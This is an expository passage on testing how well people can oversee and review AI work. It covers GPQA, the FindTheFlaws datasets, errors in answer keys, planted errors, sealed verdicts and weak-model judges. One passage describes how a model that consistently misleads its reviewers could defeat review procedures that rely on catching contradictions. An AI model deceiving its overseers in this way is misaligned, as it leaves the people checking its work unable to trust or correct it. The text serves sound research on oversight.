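Researchers needed harder questions to which experts still knew the answers. *GPQA* (Rein, Hou and colleagues, 2023) has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by people who had or were working toward doctorates in those fields. Other experts in the same field got 65 percent right, or 74 percent after discounting mistakes they clearly recognized afterwards. Highly skilled people from other fields got only 34 percent, although they spent more than half an hour on a typical question and could search the web. Guessing would have scored 25 percent.

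GPT-4 scored 39 percent on GPQA at the time, between the non-experts and the experts, so a sandwiching experiment was possible. By the end of 2025, OpenAI was reporting scores above 90 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 of the best questions. Non-experts could still try to supervise a current model on GPQA, because the answer key hasn't changed. But an expert in the field could no longer reliably judge the cases where the model and the key disagree.

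With a multiple-choice key, a reviewer can also get credit for rejecting a solution for the wrong reason. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat et al., 2025) therefore collected long solutions in which experts had marked or described the errors.

| Test set | Material | Source of the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Modified TheoremQA | 95 problems, mostly in mathematics and science | GPT-4 planted them and the researchers checked them |
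| GPQA Diamond Plus | 191 science questions | GPT-4 drafted them and experts made most of them subtler |
| Adversarial MedQA | 319 medical questions | GPT-4's own mistakes |
| CELS | 452 arguments about law, surgery and Lojban | Models' own mistakes while arguing for either answer |
| Python650 | 648 programs | GPT-4 planted bugs in about half, and tests confirmed them |

In the medical set, on questions with a reliable answer, a single clinician passed 92 percent of GPT-4's sound solutions and rejected 44 percent of the flawed ones. The rejection rate fell to 34 percent when Recchia and colleagues counted only cases where the clinician named the same error as the reference expert. An AI model judged whether the two descriptions matched, and it may have missed some that described the same error in different words.

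A harder exercise used arguments that reached the right verdict about a program through faulty reasoning. When experienced programmers explained what was wrong with these arguments, their explanations matched the reference only 26 percent of the time. This may be partly because a bad argument can have several faults. But a correct conclusion also seems to make people less likely to notice poor reasoning, which is a problem for anyone who grades research by whether its conclusions sound right.

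The mix of right and wrong work in a test set also determines which way of judging the work without reading it scores highest. Most of the medical questions were ones that GPT-4 had got wrong, so 160 of the 222 reliable solutions were flawed. The clinician judged 58 percent of the 222 correctly, while rejecting every solution would have scored 72 percent. Organizers using such a set should compare reviewers with blanket rejection as well as with deference, or reweight the results to match the error rate in real use.

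Reviewers may also adjust to what they are told about the mix of right and wrong answers. Partway through the medical work, the clinicians learned that the model did badly on these questions. One clinician's agreement with the official answers rose from 46 to 58 percent, while the others' stayed at about 54 percent.

### When the answer key is wrong

Experts who write answer keys make the same kinds of mistakes as experts who review. In the medical set, two clinicians answered each question independently and spent a median of 29 minutes on it. On 97 of the 319 questions, neither agreed with the official answer. Some of those official answers may be wrong, but most of the clinicians trained in Britain and the questions follow American practice, so both could sometimes have been right by their own standards. Recchia and colleagues set these questions aside. They also had experts mark individual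 sentences in the CELS arguments, and the experts disagreed on about 18 percent of them.

Errors are common even in tests that were meant to be too hard for AI. FutureHouse, a non-profit that builds AI for science, audited the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a large collection of expert-written questions. In 2025 it estimated that published evidence contradicted the official answers to about 29 percent of the text-only questions. The exam's reviewers did not have to verify a full solution if doing so would take more than five minutes. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a new version of FrontierMath, its set of very difficult mathematics problems, that addressed errors in 42 percent of the problems.

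These errors make good procedures look worse and differences between procedures look smaller. Suppose each verdict is simply "right" or "wrong", and a share $e$ of the official verdicts is mistaken. If those mistakes are unrelated to the reviewer's, a reviewer whose true accuracy is $a$ will appear to score

$$a(1-e) + (1-a)e$$

If 29 percent of the answers in the key are wrong ($e = 0.29$), a perfect reviewer scores 71 percent and a reviewer who is right 80 percent of the time scores about 63 percent. The real gap of 20 points shrinks to about 8. The organizer would need nearly six times as many questions to measure the gap as precisely as with an error-free key.

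Errors in the answer key matter more as models improve. If a key and a model are each wrong on 5 percent of 1,000 questions, independently of each other, the key is right and the model wrong on about 48, and the reverse is true on another 48. About half of the model's apparent mistakes are then mistakes in the key, and reviewers who accept the model's correct answers on those questions are marked wrong.

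The natural remedy for errors in the answer key is to have new experts recheck every question on which the model and the key disagree, without knowing which answer came from which. They should also recheck a random sample of the questions on which the two agree. Otherwise, they will correct the key only where its errors lower the model's score, and will never find the questions on which both give the same wrong answer. Those shared mistakes matter most for a review procedure, because a wrong answer looks best supported when the model and the key agree on it.

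### When no expert knows better than the model

A sandwiching experiment needs an expert who can tell whether the result is good. For a 43-million-line proof or a model's six-week study, there may be no such person, so the organizer has to test the procedure on easier work and assume that the results carry over. The organizer can examine that assumption by repeating the test at several levels of difficulty. If reviewers beat deference by 12 points on undergraduate problems, 7 on graduate problems and 1 on recent research, the organizer shouldn't expect any benefit on harder work. If the gain holds steady at every level, there is more reason to expect the procedure to help on harder work, though no guarantee.

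The models in these experiments also mostly made honest mistakes, at least when they weren't assigned a side. In the study with GPT-3.5, successful participants often restarted the conversation, rephrased the question and noticed that the answer had changed. A model that was trying to mislead them, or that consistently held a false belief, would give the same answer each time. A procedure that depends on catching contradictions could therefore pass every test on today's models and fail on a more consistent one. Researchers can test for this by instructing or training a model to defend wrong answers as convincingly as possible, but they can't be sure that it does this as well as a future model would.

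**Planted errors** are the most practical substitute for an expert who knows better than the model. An organizer who has someone break line 4,000 of a program or proof knows that line is wrong without having to understand the whole work. Like the errors researchers planted in medical papers, these errors measure how often reviewers find the kinds of mistakes people thought to plant. They provide little evidence about how often reviewers find other kinds. The original work may also contain errors that nobody planted, and reviewers get no credit for finding those.

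Planting errors also takes a lot of expert work. Recchia and colleagues started with 187 solved TheoremQA problems and kept only 95, because some original solutions were wrong or too sketchy to verify and some of the planted errors weren't reasonable. In four of the 95, the planted mistakes still led to the right final answer. For the science questions, experts had to revise 165 of GPT-4's 198 drafts to make the errors harder to spot.

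Sometimes the correct answer becomes known only after the review. An organizer can have reviewers judge new proofs now, seal their verdicts, and compare them with formal proofs when those are finished. The same method works for predictions about an experiment's outcome. This tests the procedure on real frontier work, with the model's own errors, and nobody involved can know the answer in advance. However, it is slow, and the sample is usually small. If reviewers approve 100 proofs, and 20 chosen at random all turn out to be correct, up to 14 percent of the approved proofs could still be wrong.

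The proofs have to be chosen at random because the ones that people manage to formalize first are likely to be sound. An AI can also repair an argument while translating it, as the experiment with the bad polynomial proof showed, so somebody has to record whether the written proof was correct or only the theorem was. Similarly, an experiment can confirm a prediction that was based on wrong reasoning.

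Finally, **a weaker model can take the human role** and judge a larger model's work, while an answer key or a still stronger model supplies the right answer. Researchers can run thousands of these trials in a day and vary the gap in ability between judge and model, which would be far too expensive with people. In a 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues that used weak models as judges, debate was not consistently better overall than a single adviser arguing for the answer it preferred, but judges did better with debate when that answer was wrong. The GPT-3.5 experiment later found a similar pattern in people.

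Trials that use a weak model as the judge can show that a procedure gives a weaker judge enough information to find the truth. They show much less about how people will use it, because people can get bored or hesitate to contradict a famous laboratory's system, and the weak model may have biases of its own. An organizer can use weak models to discard procedures that fail even without these human difficulties, then test the rest on people, using work with planted errors and comparing their scores with what they would get by simply accepting the answers of the model under review.
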